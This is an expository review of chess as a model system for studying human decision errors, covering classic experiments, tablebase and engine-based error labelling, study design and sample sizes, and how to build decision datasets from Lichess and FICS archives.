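# Chess as a model system for studying human decision errors

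## What a study of human error needs and how chess supplies it

Psychologists have studied chess players since the 1890s. In the past decade or so, researchers have also used the game to study when and why people make wrong decisions. Chess suits this work because there are records of hundreds of millions of games, even strong players make mistakes in many positions, and computers can now identify many of those mistakes. These researchers treat chess as a model system, a task they study because its data let them investigate a general question cleanly. Geneticists similarly use fruit flies to learn about heredity in general.

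Decision errors are hard to study outside chess. If a doctor sends home a patient with chest pain, a researcher hoping to learn something general from that decision would want thousands of similar ones, a record of what the doctor knew and how much time there was, and a way to tell whether the decision was right. The outcome is a poor guide, since patients sometimes recover after bad decisions and die after good ones. A panel of other doctors could judge the decision, but they may share the first doctor's blind spot.

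The unit of data in a study of human error is the decision instance, a record of one choice and its circumstances. In chess, it consists of the position, the player, the time on the clock and the move played. Researchers also need ground truth, an assessment of the choice that does not depend on the person who made it.

### Three requirements, two of them in tension

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) give the clearest statement of what a model system for error should offer, in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*. Programmers ordinarily train an algorithm on problems paired with correct answers, so that it learns to answer correctly. Anderson and colleagues began by adding people's answers to the data, so that the algorithm learns instead to recognise the problems people will get wrong.

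A study of human error needs a task that provides thorough measurements of the context of each decision, for a very large number of decisions. The task should challenge even highly skilled people. An algorithm should also be able to determine, with a feasible amount of computation, whether each candidate decision is correct.

They used "context" to mean chiefly the skill of the person deciding, the time available and the difficulty of the decision. A data set that lacks one of these can mislead researchers about the others. If strong players tend to reach harder positions than weak ones, sorting error rates by skill alone will make skill look less useful than it is. The data set must also be large enough to separate these factors. If experts err once in fifty decisions, a thousand decisions yield about twenty errors. Sorting those errors into five bands of skill and four of remaining time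 leaves about one error per cell on average.

It is hard to find a task that is difficult even for experts and whose answers can be marked by computation. Experts can't reliably mark answers to a task that defeats them, and if a simple procedure can do the marking, as with long division, skilled people usually make only slips. A study can meet both requirements only if the marker is much more capable than the person being marked.

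Before computers played well, the only such advantage was time. For his experiments on chess thinking, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot defined a good move as one that no careful and convincing analysis can improve upon (*Thought and Choice in Chess*, 1978). A master working at leisure would supply the analysis. De Groot noted that expert agreement was the best available basis because no precise and usable machine definition yet existed. A master with more time can correct a player who had three minutes, but this method cannot expose an error that masters as a group fail to see.

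Chess programs removed that limit. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) recount in *Computers and chess masters* that programs rivalled the world's best players by the late 1990s, and that by the early 2000s leading players admitted they could not outmatch the top programs running on ordinary personal computers. People still find chess hard and make mistakes, but much stronger programs are now readily available to judge their moves.

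### The game for readers who do not play

Two players, White and Black, take turns moving pieces on a board of 64 squares. A position is the arrangement of the pieces together with whose turn it is, plus a few details of the game's history that affect the rules. Each position has a definite set of legal moves, and the player must choose one. De Groot counted the legal moves in 350 positions and found about 20 at the first move, about 40 around the seventeenth, and a mean a little above 32 over a whole game. When the player's king is under attack ("check"), there are only about four. Other estimates are somewhat higher, such as the average of 37 given in *Chess as a Behavioral Model* (2013), a review for behaviour analysts. The review lists this convenient number of choices as one of the game's advantages for research, and adds that the choices are discrete, purely cognitive and easy for a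 computer to record and score.

A game ends in a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. A win earns one point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing.

Players also have a clock, and a rule called the time control fixes how much thinking time each gets. In the tournament games de Groot had in mind, a player spent about two hours on some forty moves, an average of three minutes each, though single moves took anything from a fraction of a second to three quarters of an hour. Online games are much quicker. On the Free Internet Chess Server, from which Anderson and colleagues drew their amateur games, a large share of games allow each side three minutes in total. Because the allowance covers many moves, players must decide how much of it to spend on each one.

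Ratings measure strength. The Elo system assigns each player a number that rises and falls with results, and a difference between two ratings translates into an expected score. If the stronger player's rating is higher by 400*d* points, the expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*)).

A player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/1.1, or about 0.91 points per game. Over 100 games, that could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. Anderson and colleagues place most amateurs between 1000 and 2000 and the world's elite above 2500 or 2600, with fewer than about five people above 2800 at any time. Ratings are based on game results and don't directly count errors, so researchers have to use data to establish any link between ratings and error rates.

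Now suppose that both sides play perfectly from some position onwards. The game then has a settled result, since chess involves no dice and no hidden cards. That result is the position's minimax value. Write +1 for a White win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a Black win. A finished game has its actual result as its value. For any other position *P* with White to move,

*v*(*P*) = the maximum of *v*(*P_m*) over all legal moves *m*,

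where *P_m* is the position after the move *m*. With Black to move, the minimum replaces the maximum. A blunder, in the exact sense, is a move that worsens this value for the player who makes it, such as one that turns a forced win into a draw. At least one legal move always preserves the value, and a player whose position is already lost cannot blunder, because no worse value exists.

The definition covers all of chess, but there are too many possible sequences of moves for anyone to apply it throughout. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) uses a typical master game of 84 half-moves (a half-move is one move by one player) with 38 choices at each, which gives a number of possible sequences more than 130 digits long. Two kinds of program get around this problem in different ways.

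A chess engine searches some distance ahead from a position and scores each move, usually in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). It can do this for any position, but the scores are estimates, and in most positions they are not guaranteed to be correct.

A tablebase is a computed table that lists the minimax value of every position it covers. So far, complete tablebases exist only for positions with few pieces, while a game begins with 32. Anderson and colleagues used tables for positions with up to six pieces, including kings. Lichess, a free chess site, has since announced a full seven-piece set (*7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*) and then tables for a large subset of the eight-piece positions that arise in practice (*Op1*). Positions with few pieces can still be difficult, and in one seven-piece ending the defender can hold out for 1034 half-moves.

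### How chess became psychology's fruit fly

Research on chess players began with memory. In 1894 Alfred Binet, the French pioneer of intelligence testing, published a study of masters who play without seeing the board. By de Groot's account, Binet sent fourteen detailed questions to players in several countries and brought some Parisian masters into the laboratory at the Sorbonne. The masters reported that they knew a knight stood on a square without picturing its shape or colour, and that they remembered a position because it made sense to them. These descriptions were more abstract than the vivid visual images Binet had expected.

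In 1925 three Russian professors tested eight competitors from the grandmaster tournament in Moscow for memory, attention, reasoning and will power. Most of the tests showed no difference between the masters and control subjects. The masters did better only on memory, and only as the material came to resemble a real chess position. De Groot thought this unsurprising, since a general test of "combination power" has little but the name in common with what chess players mean by combination.

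De Groot's own experiments, first published in *Het denken van den schaker* (1946), shifted the focus from players' faculties to how they make a single decision. He set up an unfamiliar position, nearly always from a real game, and asked the subject to choose a move while thinking aloud. The 22 players he lists ranged from moderately practised amateurs to six grandmasters, including the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe. He tested them where he could, including in an Amsterdam hotel room and on a ship in the middle of the Atlantic. The masters chose better moves than the others but did not calculate further ahead.

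One of de Groot's positions, labelled A, comes close to a modern test of error. White can force a win by capturing a knight with a bishop, and de Groot gives the variations that prove it. The proof is long, but the grandmasters chose the capture on much shorter reasoning. Most of the weaker players never considered the capture, so their error lay in which moves came to mind, before any calculation.

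In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tested a master, a strong club player and a beginner. Each saw a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. With middle-game positions from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master's advantage disappeared. Chase and Simon concluded that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces, and that good candidate moves arise from this recognition. A later paper, *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reported that stronger players remember even random positions somewhat better, though the difference is much smaller than with real ones.

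The comparison of chess with the fruit fly *Drosophila* dates from the same years. Ensmenger traces it to the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who in 1965 had to justify spending expensive computer time on correspondence chess and called the game the drosophila of artificial intelligence. Herbert Simon put the comparison in print in 1973, in an article with Chase that was later reprinted in *Skill in Chess* (Simon and Chase, 1988). They argued that "psychology needs standard task environments around which knowledge and understanding can cumulate", as genetics needs model organisms.

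Ensmenger cites the fruit fly as a warning. After geneticists settled on the fly, which suited the study of how parents pass traits to offspring, that subject came to dominate their field and they neglected embryology. A model system makes some questions easier to study, and researchers drift towards them. Chess suits questions about how people choose from a short list with all the information in view. Other kinds of error, such as failing to notice that a decision is due, rarely arise when a clock is ticking and the opponent has just moved.

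### Three routes to labelled errors

None of this early work produced a large collection of moves marked right or wrong. Anderson and colleagues considered three ways of assembling one.

A researcher can choose positions in advance for which the correct answer is known, as it was for de Groot's position A. Asking players to think aloud also gives a record of their reasoning, which no database of games contains. However, this method can produce little data. De Groot used his three main positions, A, B and C, thirty times in all. Choosing the positions also didn't guarantee a known answer, since he could prove the answer only for A and said that B had no objective solution.

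Researchers can instead use engines to grade the moves of ordinary recorded games. Bilalić and colleagues analysed more than 11.6 million decisions by elite players and described the engine's superior choices as an objective benchmark. Anderson and colleagues were more sceptical. If an engine rates one move at 40 centipawns and another at 10, yet both lead to a draw, with perfect play and in practice, the lower-rated move is hard to call an error. Researchers have to pick some threshold for what counts as an error, and the resulting labels mix the player's mistakes with quirks of the engine's evaluations.

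How much engine errors matter depends on the study. A comparison of the average quality of play across decades can tolerate a good deal of noise in single verdicts, provided the noise does not favour one period, but a study of why a particular move was wrong needs an accurate verdict on that move. Engines have improved greatly since 2016, which makes bad verdicts rarer, but their evaluations are still estimates.

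The remaining option, which Anderson and colleagues chose, is to keep only positions that a tablebase covers and to label a move as an error exactly when it is a blunder. Even with this restriction, their collections of about 200 million amateur games and a million tournament games yielded 24.6 million usable decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by top players. Some positions recur thousands of times, so researchers can compare many people on the identical problem. These endings are hard enough that amateurs err often and the best players in the world still err at a rate worth measuring. The method excludes the opening and the middle game, where most of the moves in a typical game occur.

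| Route | Many instances with full context | Hard even for experts | Correctness an algorithm can compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions designed in a laboratory | Strained: rich records, but few decisions | Met if the experimenter picks well | Met by design, where an answer can be proved |
| Engine verdicts on recorded games | Met, for every phase of the game | Met | Strained: an estimate plus a chosen threshold |
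| Tablebase verdicts on solved endgames | Met, but only for positions with few pieces | Met | Met exactly |

### A different list for a different aim

Anderson and Kleinberg later co-wrote *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020), which describes Maia, a program built to predict the move a person will play, whether or not it is a good one. It too lists what a model system should provide. AI must already outplay people at the task, so that a program's own weakness does not limit the range of human skill it can match. The records must show, in fine detail, the context of each decision and the action the person chose. The decisions must come from people of widely different expertise.

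Chess meets each of these needs. McIlroy-Young and colleagues report that computers have been clearly superhuman at chess since 2005 and that people played over a billion games online in 2019. Their data come from Lichess, where players range from beginners to Magnus Carlsen, the world champion at the time. The site uses Glicko-2, a descendant of the Elo system, and gives each player a separate rating for each speed of play. The mean rating was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000.

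This list no longer includes ground truth, because imitating people requires knowing what they played, not how good the move was. A range of skill is now a separate requirement. It also helps the study of error, since master games alone cannot show how mistakes change between beginner and expert. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also insisted on matching people decision by decision. Two players, or a player and a program, can have the same overall error rate but make their mistakes in quite different positions.

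The project's other task, predicting when a player will make a serious mistake, again required a verdict on the moves, which the researchers took from the evaluations of Stockfish, a leading engine. They called the mistakes blunders, but because an engine judged them, their frequency is not comparable with the blunder rates in the 2016 study. The two measures differ even though the engine is stronger than any human. An engine can beat every human player by choosing better moves and still misjudge whether a given position is won or drawn.

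## Choosing between a laboratory study and recorded games

A researcher has to choose a source of decisions before working out how to label errors. In a laboratory study, the researcher picks the positions and observes people choosing moves. With recorded games, the researcher works with whatever a server or tournament organiser saved. A wrong choice is hard to repair later, because no statistical method will recover what a player was thinking in an online game from 2019, and thirty volunteers will rarely make enough uncommon mistakes to analyse.

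### What players considered before they moved

Think-aloud sessions give the fullest record of a single choice. De Groot sat across the board from each player and asked for every thought, right or wrong. If a player went quiet for too long, he asked what the player was thinking. The session ended only when the player moved a piece; quite a few players announced a move and then carried on thinking.

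In October 1939 the Dutch master Nico Cortlever spent fifteen minutes on position B, an ending in which Black must either hold back White's pawns or attack the white king. De Groot coded the transcript as a string of fourteen letters, one for each time Cortlever took up a possible first move. Cortlever considered seven different moves. He dismissed a bishop move as "a touch of fantasy", and he examined one rook move five times, turning to other moves in between, before playing it. A game database would record only the rook move and the fifteen minutes he spent choosing it.

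Reasoning matters to a study of error because a player can find a good move by bad reasoning. In position C, de Groot thought a pawn advance was probably Black's best move. Some of his five subjects considered the advance and even played it, but "for the wrong reasons", and none found the correct follow-up. Anyone scoring only the moves would count those players' decisions as sound.

De Groot's finding that grandmasters calculate no further ahead than weaker players rests on five grandmasters and five experts. The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that such a small sample may have hidden a real difference (Gobet and Charness, 2006, *Expertise in Chess*). Later studies that included players below expert level found some differences in search, and Charness suggested that depth of calculation grows up to that level and then levels off. If so, de Groot was right about experts and grandmasters,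 but his sample could not show how depth changes among weaker players.

De Groot acknowledged that his sessions differed from real play. The players had no clock, no tournament standing to protect and no opponent whose style they knew. They also hadn't reached the position through their own play, which the grandmaster Paul Keres said made it less interesting. The grandmasters rarely concentrated for more than five or ten minutes. Some amateurs instead felt they were sitting an examination, so de Groot would tell a wavering player that the clock was running out. He judged that none of this seriously distorted the thinking. Ericsson and Simon later argued that researchers can reproduce many everyday skills in the laboratory with representative tasks and study them by having people think aloud. Their argument is stronger for studying how players reason than for measuring how often they make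 errors, since effort and time pressure plausibly affect the error rate directly.

Chase and Simon wanted evidence that did not depend on what players say. Besides the memory test, they had each player copy a position onto a second board while the original stayed in view, and they filmed the player's glances back at it. They assumed that a player picks up one familiar group of pieces per glance. After a single glance, players usually placed successive pieces no more than two seconds apart, so Chase and Simon treated longer pauses in the memory test as boundaries between groups. The method measures how a player divides up the board, even if the player can't describe it.

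The three players worked through only 28 positions. The error bars on the memory scores come from repeated positions, so they measure how consistent this one master was, not how much masters differ. The scores also depended heavily on the choice of positions. When the master complained that some positions looked unreasonable or were taken from the middle of an exchange of pieces, Chase and Simon tried nine others from a puzzle book, and his score rose from 62% of pieces correct to 81%. The other two players also improved and the order stayed the same, but the two sets give different estimates of how much masters remember.

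### Moving one piece

Researchers in a laboratory can also change one feature of a position and keep the rest the same. Research on the Einstellung effect (from the German for "mental set"), in which a familiar solution keeps a person from finding a better one, depends on this. Abraham Luchins demonstrated the effect in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water in jugs. People who had practised one long method mostly kept using it when a shorter one was available, and 64% of them failed a later puzzle that only the short method could solve, compared with 5% of a group without the practice.

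*Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) describes a chess experiment by Pertti Saariluoma. He gave six players positions that had a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. They chose the familiar solution 67% of the time and the better one only 11%. Six matched players saw the same positions with one piece moved so that the familiar solution no longer worked, and they found the better one 69% of the time. The first group presumably had the skill to find it too, but missed it because the familiar solution came to mind.

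Bilalić and colleagues found that with the familiar solution on the board, experts solved problems about as well as players three standard deviations below them in skill. Gobet and Charness put a standard deviation at about 200 Elo points, so the loss is roughly 600 points. The effect shrank as expertise grew.

In one of these problems, described in Scientific American, players had to give checkmate as quickly as possible. They could do it in five moves with a well-known pattern called smothered mate, or in three moves another way. Players who spotted the smothered mate seemed unable to see the three-move solution. When the experimenters moved a bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked, players found the shorter solution.

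In *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (2010), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report eye-tracking evidence that a player's first idea draws the eyes towards squares that fit it and away from squares that don't, even when the player believes they are looking for alternatives. A think-aloud transcript alone could mislead a researcher here, because an honest player would report a search that was hardly taking place.

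Chase and Simon noted that eye movements show roughly where a person is looking, but not which pieces the person sees peripherally or what the person makes of them. The problem is worse with experts, who in several experiments reviewed by Gobet and Charness looked more often at empty squares between pieces and took in more at each glance. The evidence for the blocking effect is strong because the eye data, the players' reports and the effect of moving a single piece support one another.

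Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, also tested positions in which the familiar move was a serious mistake. All of the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and their attention gradually moved away from it. The Einstellung effect may therefore be strongest when the first idea is good enough. In the smothered-mate problem, a player who chooses the slower of the two forced wins fails the experimenter's task but does not blunder, because the minimax value is still a win. A researcher who looked only for blunders in recorded games would miss this kind of failure.

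### What recorded games add and what they lack

Players in recorded games are trying to win, and they have a clock, an opponent and a rating to protect. De Groot's sessions had none of these. But someone playing a three-minute game online late at night may care less than a volunteer who wants to impress a professor, so researchers should be careful about treating every recorded game as serious.

Archives also include players whom no laboratory could recruit. Bilalić and colleagues followed the world's top 20 players from 1985 to 2021, and researchers can no longer test the top 20 of 1985 at the strength they had then. Online archives also include huge numbers of beginners, whereas laboratory samples often come from one club or university. PsyPost's *Pattern recognition drives early chess skill development* reports on a study of 51 university students, all amateurs with six to 24 months of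 training, which is a fair-sized sample for the field.

Studying rare errors is perhaps the best reason to use an archive. Gobet and Charness cite a count in which top grandmasters made 5.02 serious errors per 1,000 moves in classical games and 6.85 in rapid games, where they had about a sixth of the time. Psychologists disagree about what this small difference implies about how grandmasters think. At those rates, 600 moves would contain three or four errors. A researcher would need about 28,000 moves from each type of game to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

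The main drawback of using recorded games is that positions aren't randomly assigned to players, so the people who reach a position may differ from those who don't. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026) gives an example. Park took 1,661 common opening positions from Lichess that the engine Stockfish rates within 10 centipawns of level and that occurred 16.1 million times in total in one month. After Park adjusted for the players' ratings, one side typically scored about two percentage points more than expected, and the same positions favoured the same side in two non-overlapping sets of accounts.

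These positions may be harder to play for one side, or the players who steer towards them may have studied them at home. Park also looked at thinking time. In the positions with the most reliable imbalance, the side that did worse spent 67% longer on its move. That fits both explanations, since a hard decision takes time and a prepared player replies quickly. Collecting another 16 million occurrences in the same way would not distinguish between them.

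Researchers using recorded games can regain some control over the position when it recurs often, as the most common endings studied by Anderson and colleagues do. Comparing players on one such position removes differences between positions but leaves differences in how the players got there. Researchers are also limited to positions that players happened to reach. If an interesting position appears in the archive but the same position with one bishop shifted does not, they can't compare the two.

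Game archives don't record what players were thinking, only, at best, how long they spent on each move. Researchers have tried to infer more from the results. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, Gobet and Simon (1996) studied games in which a top grandmaster played a half-dozen grandmasters at once, with little time for each move. He performed only slightly below his usual rating, and they concluded that recognising patterns matters much more at that level than looking ahead. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that because he had little time to calculate, he did little of it. In a laboratory study, a researcher could have asked him to think aloud, as de Groot did with his players.

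In a laboratory, an experimenter can randomly assign positions, hints or thinking time, but not players' ratings. Comparisons of strong and weak players are therefore observational in both laboratory studies and recorded games, and are confounded by any other differences between the groups, such as age, education or hours of practice.

### How many decisions are enough

Suppose players err in 2% of decisions, and a researcher tests 30 players on 20 positions each. That gives 600 decisions and about 12 errors. If the decisions are independent, the 95% margin of error on the error rate is

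1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the error rate and *n* the number of decisions. With *p* = 0.02 and *n* = 600, this is about 1.1 percentage points. The study can say that the rate is probably between 0.9% and 3.1%, which is too vague for most purposes. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of *n*, cutting it to 0.1 points takes about 125 times as many decisions, or roughly 75,000.

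Decisions by the same person are not independent, though. Someone who erred once is a little more likely than average to err again. If each player contributes *m* decisions and the correlation between two decisions by one player is ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

With 50 decisions per player and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 3.45, which raises the 75,000 decisions to about 260,000, from some 5,200 players. Taking fewer decisions from each of more players is more efficient. At five per player, the factor drops to 1.2, and about 90,000 decisions from 18,000 players would be enough. This is easy with an archive, because the researcher can cap the number of decisions per account. Park instead weighted each position by a count that discounts repeated games by the same account.

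Positions cause the same problem, and it is often worse in a laboratory. If thirty people all get position 7 wrong, the researcher learns a lot about that position but little about others. If the correlation between two decisions on the same position is again 0.05, a study with 20 positions cannot reduce the margin of error on the rate for positions of that kind below about 1.4 points, however many players take part. A study can therefore include many decisions and still give an imprecise estimate because it used only 20 positions or three players.

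Laboratory studies with a few dozen people can still find effects because they mostly test whether a condition changes the error rate, and they use positions where errors are common. Suppose noise in the room raises the odds of an error (the number of errors divided by the number of correct decisions) by half. The table gives the number of decisions needed for an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the usual 5% significance level, assuming the decisions are independent.

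| Error rate in quiet | Error rate with noise | Decisions needed in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.75% | about 15,800 |
| 2% | 3.0% | about 4,000 |
| 10% | 14.3% | about 910 |
| 50% | 60% | about 385 |

At 20 decisions per player, the experiment needs about 400 players if they err 2% of the time and about 39 if they err half the time. The same change in odds moves a 50% error rate by ten points but a 2% rate by only one, which more than makes up for the wider margin of error at 50%. Positions that nearly everyone gets right, or nearly everyone gets wrong, therefore provide little information about what causes errors. Saariluoma could use two groups of six because moving one piece raised the rate of the better solution from 11% to 69%.

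A laboratory study can manage with less data by using positions that about half the players fail, but this assumes that the condition being studied affects hard positions as it does ordinary ones. Researchers seldom test that assumption. Noise, for example, might mainly cause slips in easy positions, where a calm player almost never errs, and an experiment using only hard positions could then miss the effect entirely. The 50% error rate also can't be generalized beyond the experiment, because the researcher chose the positions to produce it.

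### Designs that combine the two

In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) asked whether a player does better after being given the engine's best move or a move suited to how people of that strength actually continue. The engine's choice may be best only for someone who finds all the difficult moves that follow. They trained a model on 256 million positions from Lichess to predict both human moves and the results of human play. In simulated games the two kinds of advice differed by only 0.3 to 2.5 percentage points, and they estimated that a test on randomly drawn positions could take tens of thousands of games.

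The researchers used the model to select 100 positions in which it predicted that the human-oriented move would do at least 20 points better. They recruited 20 players from local chess clubs and gave each one 30 positions suited to their rating, for a total of 600 games. Each game started after a typical human move, the engine's move or the human-oriented move, chosen at random, and the player then finished it against a program that imitates people.

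Among players rated below 2000, the human-oriented move led to clearly better results than either alternative. The model had predicted a 20-point advantage at every level, but the advantage was over 35 points at the lowest level, and among stronger players the move did no better than the engine's. Further simulation with the same model would not have exposed these errors, so the experiment was worth running even at this size. But the gaps apply to positions chosen for large gaps, and the 600 games came from only 20 people, six or seven in each rating band. The players also did not choose the starting move, so the experiment did not test whether people would follow such advice.

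Random assignment needs some care when positions differ in difficulty. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) describes a simple solution. The experiment compares people solving puzzles with no help, with a strategy written by a person, and with a strategy written by a language model. The 30 puzzles are split into three sets of ten. One group of participants gets the first set without help, the second with the human strategy, and the third with the model's. The sets rotate among the conditions for the other two groups. Every participant works under all three conditions and sees each puzzle once. Each puzzle appears under every condition, so no condition can look better merely because it had easier puzzles.

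Other researchers have added the missing clock and opponent to think-aloud studies. In *Turing tests in chess*, Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024) had 24 players think aloud during eight blitz games each, with five minutes per side. The opponent was a person, Maia (a model that predicts human moves), or Stockfish at weakened or full strength. The study tested whether players can tell people from machines, but researchers could use the same setup to learn what players overlook during a live game. Talking may slow players down, which matters more in blitz than in de Groot's untimed sessions.

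Researchers can also use some laboratory instruments where people already play. For *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess*, a project on people and programs playing as a team, researchers wrote a browser extension that records cursor positions and other interactions during games on Chess.com. The site supplied research accounts so that the extension would not break its fair-play rules. Cursor positions indicate attention much less precisely than eye tracking, but recording them needs no special equipment. A platform described in *Research platform overview* follows people for longer. More than 200 chess-club students trained on it for 12 weeks in two conditions, while the software logged what help they used. Both conditions gave the same alerts at critical positions.

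The most direct way to combine the two methods is to find a pattern in an archive and then test it with random assignment. Park has announced a study of this kind, which is preregistered, meaning that the analysis plan is fixed in public beforehand. It will randomly assign people to play both sides of a position. If the imbalance remains when nobody has chosen the line, home preparation is no longer a good explanation. The laborious step of searching the archive is already done, and it identified the 71 positions, out of 1,661 candidates, where the imbalance is largest and repeats.

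### Making the choice

It helps to write down the intended conclusion before choosing. If it is a rate, such as "players rated 1500 err in 2% of such endings", the decisions should come from recorded games, because in a laboratory the rate depends largely on which positions the researchers choose. If it concerns what players saw, considered or rejected, researchers need to observe them while they think, preferably using more than one method.

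To support a causal claim, the researcher needs to assign the conditions being compared, whether in a laboratory or online, unless an outside event has already assigned them. In that case, recorded games may be enough. If an experiment is feasible, the researcher should next estimate how many errors it will produce. If the estimate is only a dozen, the positions need to be harder or the plan needs to change. The researcher should also count players and positions separately from decisions, because the number of players or the number of positions, whichever is smaller, often limits the study more than the number of decisions does.

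When both sources are available, which to use first depends on what is already known. A researcher who doesn't know where errors occur should start with an archive, which is easy to search, and then test volunteers on only the few positions that matter. The order is reversed for the Einstellung effect. Laboratory experiments have established that a familiar idea can block a better one, but they don't show how often this harms players in ordinary games. To find out, a researcher could search an archive for positions where a familiar move competes with a better one, and compare them with similar positions where the familiar move is unavailable.

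## Assembling decisions from game databases

A researcher using recorded games must turn files of complete games into decision instances. The first step is to choose an archive, because some have clock times but identify players only by nickname, while others have birth years and whole careers but no moves.

### The main archives

Lichess publishes every rated game played on its site since January 2013, in monthly files. By June 2026 the files for standard chess held 7,949,495,674 games. Each record gives the account names, ratings, date, time control, opening, result, how the game ended, and the moves. Since April 2017 the records have also included the time left on the player's clock at each move, in whole seconds. About 6% of the games include evaluations by Stockfish. Anyone may use the files without asking permission, and Lichess' *End of Year Update 2025* counts more than 200 academic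 papers that relied on the site's open data.

The Free Internet Chess Server (FICS), where Anderson and colleagues found their amateur games, has an older archive. Van Kervinck (2009), in *100 million FICS games*, released its first ten years as a single download. Volunteers now run the archive as the FICS Games Database, which has rated games from November 1999 but move times for all games only from November 2008. The database's *2013 stats* show 29.5 million games and 83,384 active players, while its 2023 figures show 3.8 million games and 6,693 active players. Over the same decade, games between a person and a computer rose from 4.4% to 9.9% of all games. Researchers who compared error rates across those years without removing the computers would mistake some of the computers' accuracy for human improvement.

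ChessBase (2026) reports that MegaBase, its commercial collection of tournament games, contains 11,866,453 games, the earliest from Valencia in 1475. Traditional score sheets list the moves but not the time spent on each, so such collections are better suited to studying past masters than time pressure. For recent tournaments, Lichess offers 1,146,297 games it has broadcast since 2020. Almost all have engine evaluations, and the records can include clock times and the players' identity numbers from FIDE, the International Chess Federation.

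Federations also keep rating records. In *Chess databases as a research vehicle in psychology*, Vaci and Bilalić (2016) released the German federation's records, which contain 2,108,908 observations of 131,147 players between 1980 and 2007. The records list each player's birth year, gender, rating, number of games and tournament performance. They contain no moves, so researchers must get decisions from another source, but can use the records to add each player's age and career history. Vaci and Bilalić used biographical details to match 13,488 people between the German and FIDE records, and researchers could link tournament games to careers in a similar way.

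### From a monthly file to a decision instance

The Lichess file for June 2026 is 28.2 gigabytes and expands about sevenfold when unpacked. *Aix*, a free add-on for the database program DuckDB, stores the games compactly and lets researchers search moves, clocks and evaluations together. Counting where every king moved in the December 2025 games took about 92 seconds on a fast desktop.

Researchers usually filter games by speed first. Lichess classes a game by its estimated length, which is the starting time plus 40 times the increment (the seconds a player gains with each move). Games under 3 minutes are bullet, those from 3 to 8 minutes are blitz, and those from 8 to 25 minutes are rapid. A five-minute game with no increment is blitz, but adding a five-second increment brings it to 500 seconds, which makes it rapid. In a sample from May 2026, *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral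 Cloning in Chess* (2026) found that 49% of positions came from blitz, 38% from bullet and 13% from rapid. A study that pools all three speeds will mostly describe very fast play.

Researchers should calculate each game's time-control class instead of relying on the label in the file. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, filtered the whole archive to train a chess program and found that the label "Classical" had changed meaning. It covered games of 8 minutes or more until April 2017, and only games of 25 minutes or more afterwards. Filtering on the label kept 28.8% of the games from January 2013 but 0.6% of those from June 2026.

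The next step is to drop abandoned games and games with bots, which Lichess marks with a "BOT" title. Badanin removed games lost on time, which made up 24.5% of blitz games, and cut the remaining games off at the first move where the player had less than 15 seconds left. These filters are sensible for teaching a program good chess, but in a study of error they delete the most hurried decisions, so the overall error rate comes out too low and time pressure looks less harmful than it is. It is better to keep these moves and record how much time the player had.

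The file stores moves, so a program has to replay each game to recover the position before every decision. It should also keep castling rights and any en passant capture (a special pawn capture available for one turn only), because two identical-looking boards can allow different moves. The time spent on a move is

previous clock reading + increment − current clock reading,

where both readings belong to the same player. Lichess prints a sample record to explain its format, and White's last move in it gives this decision instance:

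| Part of the instance | Value | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | White to move after 24 half-moves | Replay the game |
| Player | "Abbot", rated 2100 | Name and rating fields |
| Time left before moving | 11 seconds | White's previous clock reading |
| Time spent | 9 seconds | 11 + 0 − 2 |
| Move | Pawn to b3 | Move list |
| Engine evaluation | From −12 to −414 centipawns | Evaluations before and after the move |

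White then lost on time. Badanin's rules would remove this mistake both because of how the game ended and because the clock was low. The sample is also inconsistent, since its time-control field gives each side five minutes but both clocks start at 30 seconds. Comparing the time control with the starting clocks is an easy check on real games too.

A negative thinking time is another warning sign. In the sample broadcast game, White has 1 minute 11 seconds left before move 40 and 31 minutes 15 seconds after it. With the 30-second increment, the formula gives a thinking time of minus 29 minutes 34 seconds. The players had evidently received an extra half hour at move 40, which is missing from the time-control field. Adding it back gives a believable 26 seconds.

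Each player's first move has no earlier clock reading to subtract from, and whole-second readings are too coarse for bullet games, where many moves take less than a second. Lichess has a separate export with clock times in hundredths of a second for 2013 to 2021. Researchers also need a rule for missing readings. *Otter* (2026), which describes a model of human play in rapid games, leaves out games without clock data. *Amadeus* (2026) uses a filter for hurried moves that never treats a missing reading as a sign of time pressure. In an error study, this filter would count some hurried moves as unhurried and shrink the measured effect of time pressure.

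### Removing moves played from memory

Players make many opening moves from memory. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) compares thinking times with engine evaluations in 1,000 blitz games. Players generally took longer when the two best moves were close in value, but they often played quickly in the opening, where close values are common. They probably did so because they had memorised the moves. Including these moves in a dataset lowers the error rate, probably most for strong players, who know more theory. This exaggerates strong players' advantage in decision-making and makes quick decisions look more accurate than they are.

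*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) reports that, among players rated 2500 or more, 34.6% of the test decisions in the first ten half-moves repeated a move the same player had made in the same position in the training data. After the twentieth half-move, 0.7% did. Dropping the first ten moves by each side, as the developers of the latest Maia model do when they test it, should therefore remove most recalled moves.

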